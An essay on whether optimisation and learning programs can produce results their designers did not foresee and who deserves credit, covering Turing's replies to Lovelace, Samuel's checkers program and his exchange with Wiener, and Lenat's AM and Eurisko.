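# Whether optimisation programs can produce results their designers did not foresee, and who gets the credit

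## Optimisation programs, and four senses of "programmed in"

An optimisation program generates candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Engineers use such programs to shape antennas and plan delivery routes, and researchers use them to train game-playing programs, design physics experiments and look for proofs. Since the 1950s the results have occasionally startled the people who wrote the programs, a few of whom had thought the result impossible. People often then argue about whether a program can produce anything its designers did not put there, given that a computer only carries out instructions, and about who deserves the credit or blame for what it produces.

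Sceptics answer both questions by saying that whatever the program found was programmed in. "Programmed in" has at least four meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how the programs work.

### How the programs work

The search space is the set of all candidates the program can represent. The objective is the measure it has to raise or lower. The evaluator scores a candidate on the objective, and it can be a few lines of code, a simulator or a physical bench test. The program works in a loop, proposing candidates, scoring them and using the scores to guide the next proposals, until time or money runs out.

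The loop can be very crude. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the toy example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count upwards from 51 or draw numbers at random until one works (81 does). Random drawing wastes effort on repeats, while counting may mean going through a long run of numbers with no solution first. With either method, a failed number gives no clue about where to look next, because a number either works or it doesn't. In most optimisation problems, however, candidates can be nearly right, and it makes sense to look for better ones close to those that are already good.

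Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. People in this field call the objective "fitness". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers, gives the example of a legged robot. The fitness function measures how far each controller walks the robot before it falls, and the controllers that get farthest become the parents of the next generation. Some researchers leave out the fitness function and let small self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time, which is more like natural evolution than engineering. Turing sketched the engineering version in 1950. He compared the structure of a learning machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He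 expected this process to be faster than natural evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation to fix it.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. The candidates here are rules for what to do in each situation. Turing described this too, with a reward signal that makes the events just before it more likely to recur and a punishment signal that makes them less likely. He also saw the method's weakness, which is that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. This is why reinforcement learning uses enormous numbers of trials. Self-play, which means training a game-playing program on games against copies of itself, is appealing because it supplies those trials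 without a human opponent.

The newest variety replaces random mutation with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. The model receives some of the best candidates so far, usually as short programs, and writes a variant. The evaluator runs and scores the variant, and good variants go into the next request. The model's role is fairly close to the one Turing gave his experimenter, because the changes it proposes have some chance of making sense. It also makes credit harder to assign. The training text may include earlier human work on the same problem, so an outsider can find it hard to tell what the search discovered and what the model already contained.

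### Twenty cities

Suppose a driver must visit 20 cities once each and return to the starting city by the shortest route. Once the starting city is fixed, the other 19 can follow in 19! orders. Every route has the same length as its reverse, so only 19!/2 routes need checking, or about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a billion per second would need nearly two years.

A short program does much better. It starts with the cities in random order, reverses some stretch of the tour, and keeps the change if the total distance has dropped. It repeats this until none of the 170 tours that a single reversal can produce is shorter, then records the tour and starts again from a new random order. After a thousand starts it prints the shortest tour it has found. This is usually the shortest possible tour, but it isn't guaranteed to be, because a tour that no single reversal improves can still be longer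 than a quite different one.

The programmer knows every line of this program, but before running it she does not know which city will come tenth. Was the answer programmed in?

- Written in: the answer stands in the code. This is false here. It would be true of a program whose single line printed a stored tour.
- Reachable: the answer lies in the search space. True, and just as true of the longest tour and of all the others.
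- Determined: the answer follows from the code, the data and the random seed, which is the number that starts off the program's stream of pseudo-random choices. True. With the same distances and the same seed, every run ends in the same tour.
- Asked for: the answer meets the objective. Also true. She asked for a short tour and got one.

These names are not standard terms, but they are useful because "it was programmed in" sounds like a claim that the answer was written in, while the evidence people offer for it nearly always shows only that the answer was reachable or determined. Reachability is a poor basis for credit. If the program's author deserves credit for the best tour because she made it representable, she deserves equal credit for the worst. Determination is a fact about the run, and she still doesn't know which city comes tenth. "Asked for" is a better basis, since setting the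 right goal can be most of the work, but it doesn't make her the designer of the result, just as a client who asks for a cheap bridge hasn't designed it.

These senses are not always easy to separate. If she had started the program from a tour that a colleague had carefully drawn by hand, most of the answer would have been written in, and the search would have made only small improvements. "Determined" also applies less well when the evaluator is a physical test, because the score can then depend on things that are not in the code, such as the temperature of a chip.

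Credit needs a finer division than "the human" and "the machine". Six contributions go into a result of this kind, and again the list is a working tool with no standing outside these pages:

- The question. Somebody had 20 deliveries to make.
- The building blocks. The author decided to represent a tour as an ordered list and to change it by reversals.
- The objective, in this case total distance.
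- The examples or training data. The tour program has none (the table of distances is part of the question).
- The search. The author wrote the procedure and the computer did the working out.
- The recognition of what the search found. Here that amounts to reading a number off a screen.

Recognising the result seems a formality in this example, but elsewhere it can be the decisive step. Lehman and colleagues describe how Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon built Aevol, a model of evolving genomes, to study how genes come to be arranged in order. They found nothing useful about gene order. Knibbe complained to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that the only clear signal was trivial, since it showed only that both the coding and non-coding parts of the genome varied in size with the mutation rate. Duret told her that the non-coding finding was a scoop, because theory had led people to expect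 the effect only in coding sequence. The program had already produced the result, but Knibbe had not recognised its importance until Duret pointed it out.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

The sceptic's position is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Her last note begins by warning against exaggerating the machine's powers. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and its role was to help them make available what they already knew.

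Later writers have made Lovelace's claim stronger than it was. Turing pointed out in a footnote that her sentence does not contain the word "only", although the popular version (a machine can only do what we tell it) depends on that word. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) goes further and interprets her as saying that any creativity in the output belongs to the person who made the machine. Her sentence is about the engine and does not address who gets credit. Just before the famous note, she allowed that one might invent arbitrary laws for series, set the engine to work on them, and get numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted that this would be of much practical use.

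The phrase "know how to order" is also ambiguous. The author of the tour program knows how to order the search, but she does not know how to dictate the tour. Lovelace's sentence is true of this program if it refers to the search and false if it refers to the tour.

The better known of Turing's two replies addresses a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines surprised him all the time, he wrote, largely because he calculated what to expect "in a hurried, slipshod fashion". He would assume that two voltages were the same, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the experiment. He expected critics to attribute such surprises to a creative act in his own mind and give the machine no credit. He replied that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine. He thought the objection rested on a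 fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences, which leads people to see no merit in merely working those consequences out.

That diagnosis fits the 20-city example. The author has the distances and the program, which together entail the tour, but she still doesn't know what the tour is.

Turing's other reply comes later in the paper, under the heading of learning machines. He argued that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, even if he can predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims at a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing also addressed the apparent paradox of a machine changing its rules when those rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He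 said that the deepest rules stay fixed and that learning alters lesser ones with only temporary validity, and he compared this with the Constitution of the United States. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines mattered to Turing as an answer to Lovelace in particular. This seems the stronger of the two replies, because a person can be surprised through mere carelessness, whereas more care would not obviously enable the teacher to say what the machine has learnt.

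In a 1951 BBC broadcast, Turing said that if a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something. He rejected the alternative view that the behaviour was implicit in the program and the originality belonged entirely to the programmers.

Sylvie Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, thinks Turing changed the subject, because Lovelace wrote about originating and never mentioned surprise. A rainbow may surprise someone without having originated anything, while a friend's new theorem is original even if it surprises nobody who knows the friend. Delacroix separates trivial surprises, which come from our limited capacity to store and process information, from those that make people revise their understanding of something. Even the second kind need not come from an attempt at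 originality. She argues that such an attempt requires understanding other people's shared expectations well enough to challenge them and still be intelligible. She concludes that Lovelace was right, because present machines lack that understanding.

Delacroix is right that nobody should use surprise alone to test whether a machine originated something, since surprise is a fact about the observer. Her positive account is more open to dispute. It places originality in a certain kind of effort, so no output could qualify on its own merits, however new or valuable. At one point she also relies on reachability, saying that a system that searches for stable crystal structures merely makes available what experts are already acquainted with, since they know the equations of quantum mechanics. By that standard, a mathematician who proves a theorem from familiar axioms also merely makes it available.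 This is the fallacy Turing complained of, or something very near it.

In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a harder test than surprise, the "Lovelace Test". *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) sets out its conditions: the machine produces an output, it does so by processes it could repeat, and its designer cannot explain how. The tour program fails because its author can explain afterwards every step that led to the tour, even though she could not have named it in advance. Whether a large neural network passes depends on what counts as an explanation, because its designers can describe the training procedure completely and still be unable to say why a particular input gave a particular output. In both cases, the test depends on whether the designers can explain the result afterwards, which they may be able to do even if they did not foresee it.

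### Why designers fail to foresee results

A result is foreseen if the designers could have described it before the program ran. A result can be unforeseen without being surprising. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether these came from intuition, past experience or theory. The tour program's designer did not foresee the tenth city, but it did not surprise her because she had no expectation about it.

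In her case the reason is that the computation is too long to do in one's head. Lehman and colleagues cite Turing's 1936 paper for the claim that the outcome of many programs "*cannot* be predicted without actually running" them. The paper doesn't quite support this. The result usually drawn from it is that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop, and that result depends on there being no limit on running time. An ordinary optimisation run, with a fixed number of generations or a fixed budget, always stops. Its output can therefore be computed by running it, or a copy of it, to the end, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. Where a question is undecidable, running the program may not settle it either, since a program that has not stopped after a year might still stop later. Open-ended evolution, which has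 no set stopping point, comes closer to the situation the theorem describes.

Lehman and colleagues need an idea closer to what the physicist Stephen Wolfram called computational irreducibility. Some computations have shortcuts. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, so nobody has to add them one at a time. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) calls a function irreducible if computing its n-th value means following roughly the same path as computing all the earlier values in turn. Hardly anyone proves this for a given optimisation run. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) raises the question of whether no shortcut exists or none is known. The difference hardly matters for foresight, because a designer cannot use a shortcut that nobody has found.

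*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) treats prediction as getting a machine's result faster than the machine does, and notes that the fastest program for any one finite result is always one that just prints it. The 20-city tour has a shortcut in this trivial sense, but writing that program requires already having the answer. Other shortcuts don't. An exact method that stores the best way through each subset of the cities needs some tens of millions of additions, instead of a check of 6 × 10^16 tours, though the program's author still has to run it to get the answer.

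A more interesting reason than long computation is that the world, or the program itself, has features the designers did not model. Turing's voltages were a small case of this. Lehman and colleagues report a better one from Avida, a system in which short self-copying programs evolve. The ancestor was a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Its copying loop copied one instruction, checked whether that was the last, and repeated if it was not. Peer reviewers of a paper based on Avida noticed that the evolved populations fell into two groups, one with genomes of about the original length and one with genomes about twice as long. The longer genomes arose because a mutation had put a second copy instruction into the loop, so the check came after every two copies. In a genome with an odd number of instructions, the end fell between two checks, and the copying ran through the whole genome a second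 time. The researchers knew that duplication was possible in theory, but nobody had seen that this loop, which anyone could read, allowed it.

A third reason is that the objective does not match what the designers intended. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for average speed over the ground, hoping to get walkers. At first he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A result like this, which scores well on the objective as written but defeats its purpose, is a loophole.

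How unforeseeable these results were depends on who was looking. Lehman and colleagues remark that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do with a given fitness function, though new simulations still surprise them. Hindsight bias also makes reports of surprise hard to assess, because people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Falling over, for example, looks like an obvious way to gain speed once somebody has described it. Lehman and colleagues reasonably ask readers to allow for this, but their own collection is skewed towards surprise. They put out a call for anecdotes, received more than 90, and printed 32 as a "greatest hits". The collection is good evidence that such surprises happen in many laboratories and to competent people, but it cannot support their further conclusion that surprise is common in digital evolution, because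 nobody counted the runs that went as expected. For a single case, the most useful evidence is a record, made before the run, of what the designers expected.

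## Samuel's checkers program and his dispute with Norbert Wiener

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent years of his spare time on a program that played checkers (draughts in Britain) and improved with practice. He had a first learning version in 1955 and demonstrated it on television the following February. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described the methods in enough detail to show which parts of the play came from him. In 1960, he and the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in the journal *Science* about whether such a program could go beyond its designer. Samuel said that it could not, even though by his own account his program played better than he did.

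### How the program chose a move

Samuel estimated that working out every line of play in checkers to the end would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which is too many for anyone to examine. His program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that the program will always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies worth +20 and −7, and another allows replies worth +4 and −3. The program chooses the second move, because a sensible opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −7.

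The program usually looked three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It looked further when a capture or an exchange was possible, since a score taken halfway through an exchange is misleading. A move usually took about 30 seconds on an IBM 704.

The program scored a position by measuring features such as how many squares a side could move to and how many of its pieces stood in the centre, multiplying each measurement by a weight, and adding the results. The score always included the difference in pieces, with two kings worth the same as three ordinary men.

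Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions it had encountered together with their scores. If it searched three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score already came from a three-move search, it had in effect searched six moves ahead. It could then store the new score and use it to search further in later games. Samuel also had to reduce scores slightly for each move of delay. Otherwise, a program with two kings against one could find a win on every path and have no basis for choosing the shortest.

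With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played very good openings and recognised most winning and losing endings many moves in advance. Its middle game hardly improved, and Samuel rated the program a better-than-average novice.

### Correcting the weights

The second kind of learning changed the weights. Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta, which played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights during each game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. At first Beta took over Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won, but Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games. After Alpha lost a few games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small adjustments had trapped it in a mediocre style of play.

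A win or loss gives little information about which of 16 weights was wrong, so Samuel compared the score Alpha gave a position with the score it got by looking ahead from its next turn. The later score was likely to be more accurate, so a difference between the two, which he called delta, suggested an error in the earlier one. For each feature, the program kept a correlation between −1 and +1, a running record of how often the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta. The correlation C became C + (1 − C)/N if the signs agreed and C − (1 + C)/N if they disagreed. N started at 16 and grew with use to a maximum of 256, so the correlation for a long-used feature changed slowly.

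In an example with invented numbers, Alpha scores a position at +10, and at its next turn the look-ahead gives +2. Delta is −8, so the first score was too high. A feature that counts exposed pieces had contributed −3 to that score. This moved the score in the right direction, so the feature's weight should increase. If its correlation was 0.20 and N is 16, the new correlation is 0.20 + 0.80/16 = 0.25.

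The program then compares this correlation with the largest on the list, say 0.60, which has not changed because its feature contributed nothing here. The ratio of the largest correlation to this one has fallen from 3 to 2.4. Samuel's rule rounds the ratio down to a whole number and divides the largest weight by two raised to that power, so the smaller weight rises from an eighth of the largest to a quarter.

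Samuel noticed a loophole in this scheme. A program adjusted only to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones could succeed by relying on features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by always counting the piece advantage and not letting the program alter that term. The term also determined which game the program played. Samuel pointed out that if its sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, and learning could only make it better at giving pieces away.

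In the first 28 games of self-play, the learning worked but was erratic. Alpha played extremely badly in the first seven games, winning three. It then won six of the next seven and five of the seven after that, before losing five of the last seven. Samuel blamed part of this on bad play by its opponent, Beta, which made Alpha's position look better than its scoring deserved. He changed the program to adjust its scoring less when a position turned out better than predicted, and to introduce new features less often. In the next series, Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost four and drew six. The two series aren't strictly comparable, because Beta adopted Alpha's weights less often in the second.

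### What Samuel supplied and what the program learnt

Samuel supplied the rules, the look-ahead, the form of the sum, the piece advantage and a list of 38 other features. The program used 16 of these features at a time and kept the rest in reserve. When a feature had repeatedly shown the weakest correlation, the program replaced it with one from the reserve. It therefore learnt which of Samuel's features to use, whether each was good or bad for a player, and how much each should count.

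Samuel's checkers program learned how much weight to give each feature of a board position, which Samuel did not know himself. Twenty-seven of the features were simple, and the others recorded whether two simple features were present or absent together. After 42 games of the second series, four of the five heaviest weights were on these combinations, and the fifth was on control of the centre by kings. Samuel had defined all five features, but he had not told the program to favour them.

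Samuel's results do not show that the program discovered the true importance of each feature. In the first series, at least 20 features held the top place at some point, and two returned to it with their signs reversed. The second series was much more stable, but Samuel had started it with features chosen based on the results of the first. The program may have played about equally well with several quite different sets of weights.

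Samuel had less success in ending the program's reliance on features he had chosen himself. He tried several abstract ways of scoring a position that ignored ordinary checkers concepts, including one that treated the pieces as weights on a board and calculated their moments about its axes. None of these schemes worked, although one such measure ended up among the 38 features. Samuel anticipated the criticism that the program should generate its own features, and answered that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to do it. He suggested that the program might build them from the theories of people who had studied the game, but admitted that this went against his earlier philosophy.

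By 1967 Samuel had changed how his program combined features. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* introduced "signature tables", which assign a value to a combination of features instead of adding up their separate contributions. Samuel thought the tables were much better than the weighted sum, but he was still writing the features himself.

Of the six contributions, Samuel supplied the question, the building blocks and the objective. Self-play produced the training examples, although human games were available. *Arthur Samuel*, a memorial article in *AI Magazine*, notes that checkers players had many volumes of annotated games with the good moves marked. In the 1959 experiments Samuel used such games to test the program and to choose the fixed weights for rote learning, but he resisted giving it standard openings. He designed the search, and the machine carried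 it out. Recognising an improvement was fairly easy because games have winners, though he also relied on the opinions of people who played against the program.

### How well it played

Samuel wrote in the abstract of his 1959 paper that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who programmed it. The paper contains no record of games between him and the program. Some fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable" during the third quarter of the first series, and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". It still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a corner where it could move back and forth.

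The program's wider reputation owes much to a 1962 game in which a later version beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom the publicity presented as one of the best in the country. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the much stronger checkers program Chinook, later reviewed the episode and judged that Nealey was not a master and had lost through his own mistake. Nealey won a rematch the following year.

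Samuel wrote in 1967 that his program remained unable to outplay checker masters, but the IEEE Computer Society's biography *Arthur Lee Samuel* still credits him with a program that played "championship level checkers". His dispute with Wiener didn't depend on beating masters, because a program that beats its author has exceeded the author's skill even if many other people can beat it.

### The exchange in *Science*

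Wiener, an MIT mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. People took that belief to mean that a machine must always remain under its maker's control, so they dismissed warnings about automation.

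Wiener accepted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they might understand it too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games might likewise win on points and sacrifice the country if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted.

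Wiener cited Samuel's checkers program as evidence that machines could already outdo their makers. He said it took 10 to 20 hours to become better than its programmer, somewhat longer than Samuel's figure. He conceded that its list of features was rigid, but he saw originality in its tactics and even in the weights it gave those features. He also noticed that it played the endgame clumsily, and blamed this on its using the same strategy throughout the game.

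Samuel replied in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints an abridged passage in which he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He writes that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argues that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

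Samuel was defending almost the same claim that people usually attribute to Lovelace, and "put in" is ambiguous in the same way as "programmed in". Samuel wrote the rules and the features into the program but not the learnt weights, and in his abstract he called the correct weights "unknown and unspecified". In other senses, though, the learnt weights were put in. They were reachable, because the program could represent them. In self-play, the code and the starting conditions fixed every move and so determined the weights. Samuel also asked for them, to the extent that they helped the program win.

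Samuel's statement is true if "put in" means determined. But in that sense it is true of any program that works without outside input, even one whose author has no idea what it will produce, so Wiener could have accepted it and kept his thesis. If "put in" means written in, Samuel's own checkers program is a counterexample.

The exception for malfunctions doesn't help much either. Samuel had reported that in his early experiments the program saved the wrong version of a score for later comparison, and its learning began to oscillate like an unstable electrical circuit. The machine was following its instructions correctly, but nobody had intended the oscillation, and it is a stretch to call it a subsidiary intention of Samuel's.

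Wiener overstated his case in a different way. He said that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could no longer predict his program's moves, but he still controlled it, because he could stop it whenever he liked or restore an earlier set of weights by hand. Wiener's argument for the loss of control depended on machines that act too fast for people to intervene, or whose actions people cannot undo. That worry was reasonable, but a game of checkers at 30 seconds a move is weak evidence for it.

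Samuel and Wiener largely agreed on the facts about the program. Both thought it could outplay Samuel, and both knew that he had supplied its features and that it had learned its weights through play. Their dispute over whether the result was "original" was largely about what the word meant. Wiener applied it to tactics and weights that nobody had specified. Samuel's test was much stricter, because he held that anything that followed from the programmer's instructions still belonged to the programmer.

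Samuel and Wiener did disagree in substance about people. Samuel thought it plainly wrong to regard human action as mechanical. Wiener also considered the brain superior to machines, but he described the difference as one of level. Machines were beginning to improve their own policies, and he saw no specific limit to the level they could reach. The checkers experiments could not settle this disagreement because they provided no evidence about the human will.

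Samuel and Wiener also disagreed about the dangers of machines, but Samuel's reply did not address Wiener's better examples. The bottle factory ruins its owner because it has no will and does what he specified. Wiener had made a similar point in 1952, in a passage that Samuel (1981) quotes in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He wrote that the dangers of machines did not come from any "independent will" but from human "stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Samuel could have accepted this without changing his reply. By 1960, though, Wiener was also comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, so Samuel had some excuse for thinking that Wiener believed machines had wills of their own.

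Samuel's view of the danger hardly changed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he described Wiener's later concern with automation as "an almost paranoid obsession". He believed events had shown the fears to be largely unjustified. In the same comments he criticised the Wiener of 1952 for the opposite mistake of assuming that tasks that were difficult for computers would prove impossible.

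## AM and Eurisko: discoveries credited to a program and to its author

Samuel never found a way for his program to invent its own features. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program designed solely to invent concepts. Lenat (1976) reported in his thesis, *AM*, that the program, also called AM, had started from elementary ideas about sets, defined numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and was still unproved when AM reached it. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, designed fleets that won a war-game tournament two years running.

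### How AM chose what to do next

AM began with 115 concepts, such as set, union and equality. It had no concept of number or of proof. Each concept was a record with a couple of dozen slots, for things such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth, and most of the slots were blank. The program only picked a slot of some concept and tried to fill it or check what was there, over and over. This sometimes produced new concepts, which had blank slots of their own.

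About 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, guided the work. One told the program to generalise a concept if it had very few examples. Another told it to look at extreme cases. A rule could fill a slot, create a concept, or add a task to a ranked list called the agenda. Every task needed at least one reason, and each reason had a rating between 0 and 1,000. Up to scaling, a task's priority was

√(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C),

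where the Rs are the ratings of its reasons, and A, F and C are the worths of the action, the slot and the concept. AM carried out the top task, which usually added more tasks, and then took whichever task was now at the top. A typical run covered about 200 tasks in an hour of computing time.

At any moment AM had thousands of possible tasks, and Lenat thought an observer would typically find about six of them reasonable. AM's ranking of tasks therefore did a lot to make the program look intelligent, but it contributed less to the results. When Lenat made AM alternate between the top task and a random one, the program slowed only by a factor of about two, although it no longer looked like a rational researcher.

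AM's objective was to spend its time on tasks with high ratings, not to prove a particular theorem. Lenat called this maximising "interestingness". The ratings came from AM's rules, and he admitted in a footnote that AM treated a reason as good if and only if a rule classed it as good. The objective was thus Lenat's own sense of what is worth pursuing in mathematics, written as 250 rules. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls being sceptical of AM when Lenat first described it to him, but he later came to think a related problem was worthwhile. A machine can easily generate endless true theorems, but it is unclear which ones mathematicians will find interesting, and how far that depends on the social history of their subject.

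### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

AM looked for examples of equal sets and found so few that one of its rules led it to generalise equality. This produced several looser relations, including one that held between any two collections of the same size, and AM built the natural numbers on that one. It then arrived at multiplication in four different ways and, because the four versions agreed, raised the worth it assigned to multiplication. Inverting multiplication gave the ways of factoring a number, and from these AM got the set of a number's divisors.

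In the session Lenat prints, AM next looked at numbers with very few divisors, because of the rule about extreme cases. It found no numbers without divisors, and only the number 1 had exactly one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three. All 11 were perfect squares whose square roots had exactly two divisors. AM treated this as too unlikely to be a coincidence and raised the rating of "Numbers-with-2-divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then typed an instruction to call the numbers with two divisors primes.

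A dozen tasks later, AM was looking for patterns in factorisations. It listed the ways of writing 12 as a product (12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3), proposed 13 conjectures about the list, and tested them on 26 numbers. Two survived, including the conjecture that every number has a factorisation into primes alone. AM then conjectured the unique factorisation theorem, which says that every number has only one such factorisation, with exceptions for 0 and 1.

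AM had also inverted addition, so it examined sums in a similar way. It collected 18 numbers that are the sum of two primes, found that they included all its examples of even numbers except 0 and 2, and conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It could not prove this or anything else. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which is fairly easy to guess from small cases once somebody has thought of adding primes, so the more impressive part is that AM got as far as examining sums of primes.

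### How much help AM had

In Lenat's best run, AM grew from 115 concepts to about 300. He estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. He said that AM had discovered no mathematics on its own that was new to mankind, but it did find ideas that were new to him. The rule that led AM to primes also led it to the opposite extreme, numbers with unusually many divisors, and Lenat worked out some results about these himself. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers about 60 years earlier.

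Lenat wrote that AM received no help from the user during this run, but his own list of its tasks shows that it did. At task 137 AM needed a better method for finding square roots and "had to ask user for a good one". The user also supplied methods for factoring numbers and finding their divisors, shortly before AM reached primes. AM had already defined these operations and could carry them out slowly, so the faster methods mainly saved time. Still, AM found its patterns by comparing many examples, which those methods produced.

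Lenat's larger contribution came before the run. In his thesis he explained how to work backwards from a known discovery, using primes as his example. A rule about extreme cases reduces inventing primes to inventing divisors. A rule about inverses reduces divisors to multiplication, and further steps lead back to sets and equality. He suggested analysing many discoveries this way, writing down a new rule whenever one was needed, and then running the rules forwards. AM started from sets and equality and had both rules. Lenat does not say he chose them with primes in mind, but it would be surprising if primes had not influenced the choice.

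Lenat anticipated the suspicion that he had tuned AM to produce one chain of results. He said he had considered it unfair to include a rule that could help in only one situation, and there is some evidence that the rules were general. The steps that produced unique factorisation from multiplication also produced Goldbach's conjecture from addition. When Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive in geometry as in its original domain.

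### Ritchie and Hanna's criticism, and the answer from Lisp

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider fault in AI research. People built impressive programs without always stating clearly what made them work, which left later researchers with little to build on. They argued that Lenat's published description did not match the program, and that he had partly read the discoveries into its output.

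Lenat conceded much of the first charge. The thesis lists 242 separate rules, but in the code he had often merged several into one. He later put the real number at about 150, some of them very big. He maintained that he had described the control structure correctly but the rules in too little detail.

The thesis lends some support to the second charge. Lenat said that he had "touched up" the wording of AM's output, and that most of its phrases were mere tokens. AM defined primes as numbers whose set of divisors was a "doubleton", which Lenat translated as numbers with two divisors. Lenat had also written the rule behind the most striking exchange in the session, which sounds like mature judgment. AM printed a warning that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless" and, when the user asked why, gave the reason that primes came from division and the conjecture was about addition. Lenat's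 rule attached a note to any concept found through extreme cases, saying that conjectures linking it to the original operation would probably be useful, and Goldbach's conjecture did not fit the note.

This does not mean that Lenat imagined the discoveries. AM had isolated the numbers with two divisors, and raised their rating sixfold, before the user named them primes. The name did not affect the search, but it made the result look more like a mathematician's work, and a reader of the thesis cannot easily separate what AM found from what the name suggests.

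In the same year, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* repeated the new explanation of AM's success that Lenat had put forward in 1983. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy had based on mathematical ideas about functions and lists. It created each new concept by making a small change to one of these programs. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, the changed program often expressed a worthwhile mathematical concept.

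The step from equality to size is a good example. A Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying the same test to the rest. Deleting the comparison of items leaves a program that checks only whether both lists run out at the same time. This is a test for equal length, which is the idea behind counting.

On this account, some of the credit for AM's concepts belongs to McCarthy, who supplied building blocks that made good ideas easy to reach. The account also explains why AM performed worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. Its rules suited sets and simple arithmetic, and it could not produce powerful new rules for the fields it opened up.

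### Eurisko and the Traveller fleets

*EURISKO* describes Lenat's attempt to remove this limit. Eurisko stored each rule as a concept, so rules could alter other rules. At first, the kinds of change that had turned Lisp definitions into good mathematics almost always turned good rules into useless ones. This contrast is the best evidence for the Lisp explanation. Lenat then broke each rule into dozens of small slots, chosen so that a small change would usually produce a sensible variant. AM's Lisp definitions of mathematical concepts had already had this property by luck.

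Eurisko's best-known results came from a science-fiction war game, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and each ship had about 50 parameters. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko varied the fleet, fought simulated battles that took 2 to 30 minutes of computing time, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. One rule was that the right choice in this game is nearly always near, but not at, an extreme.

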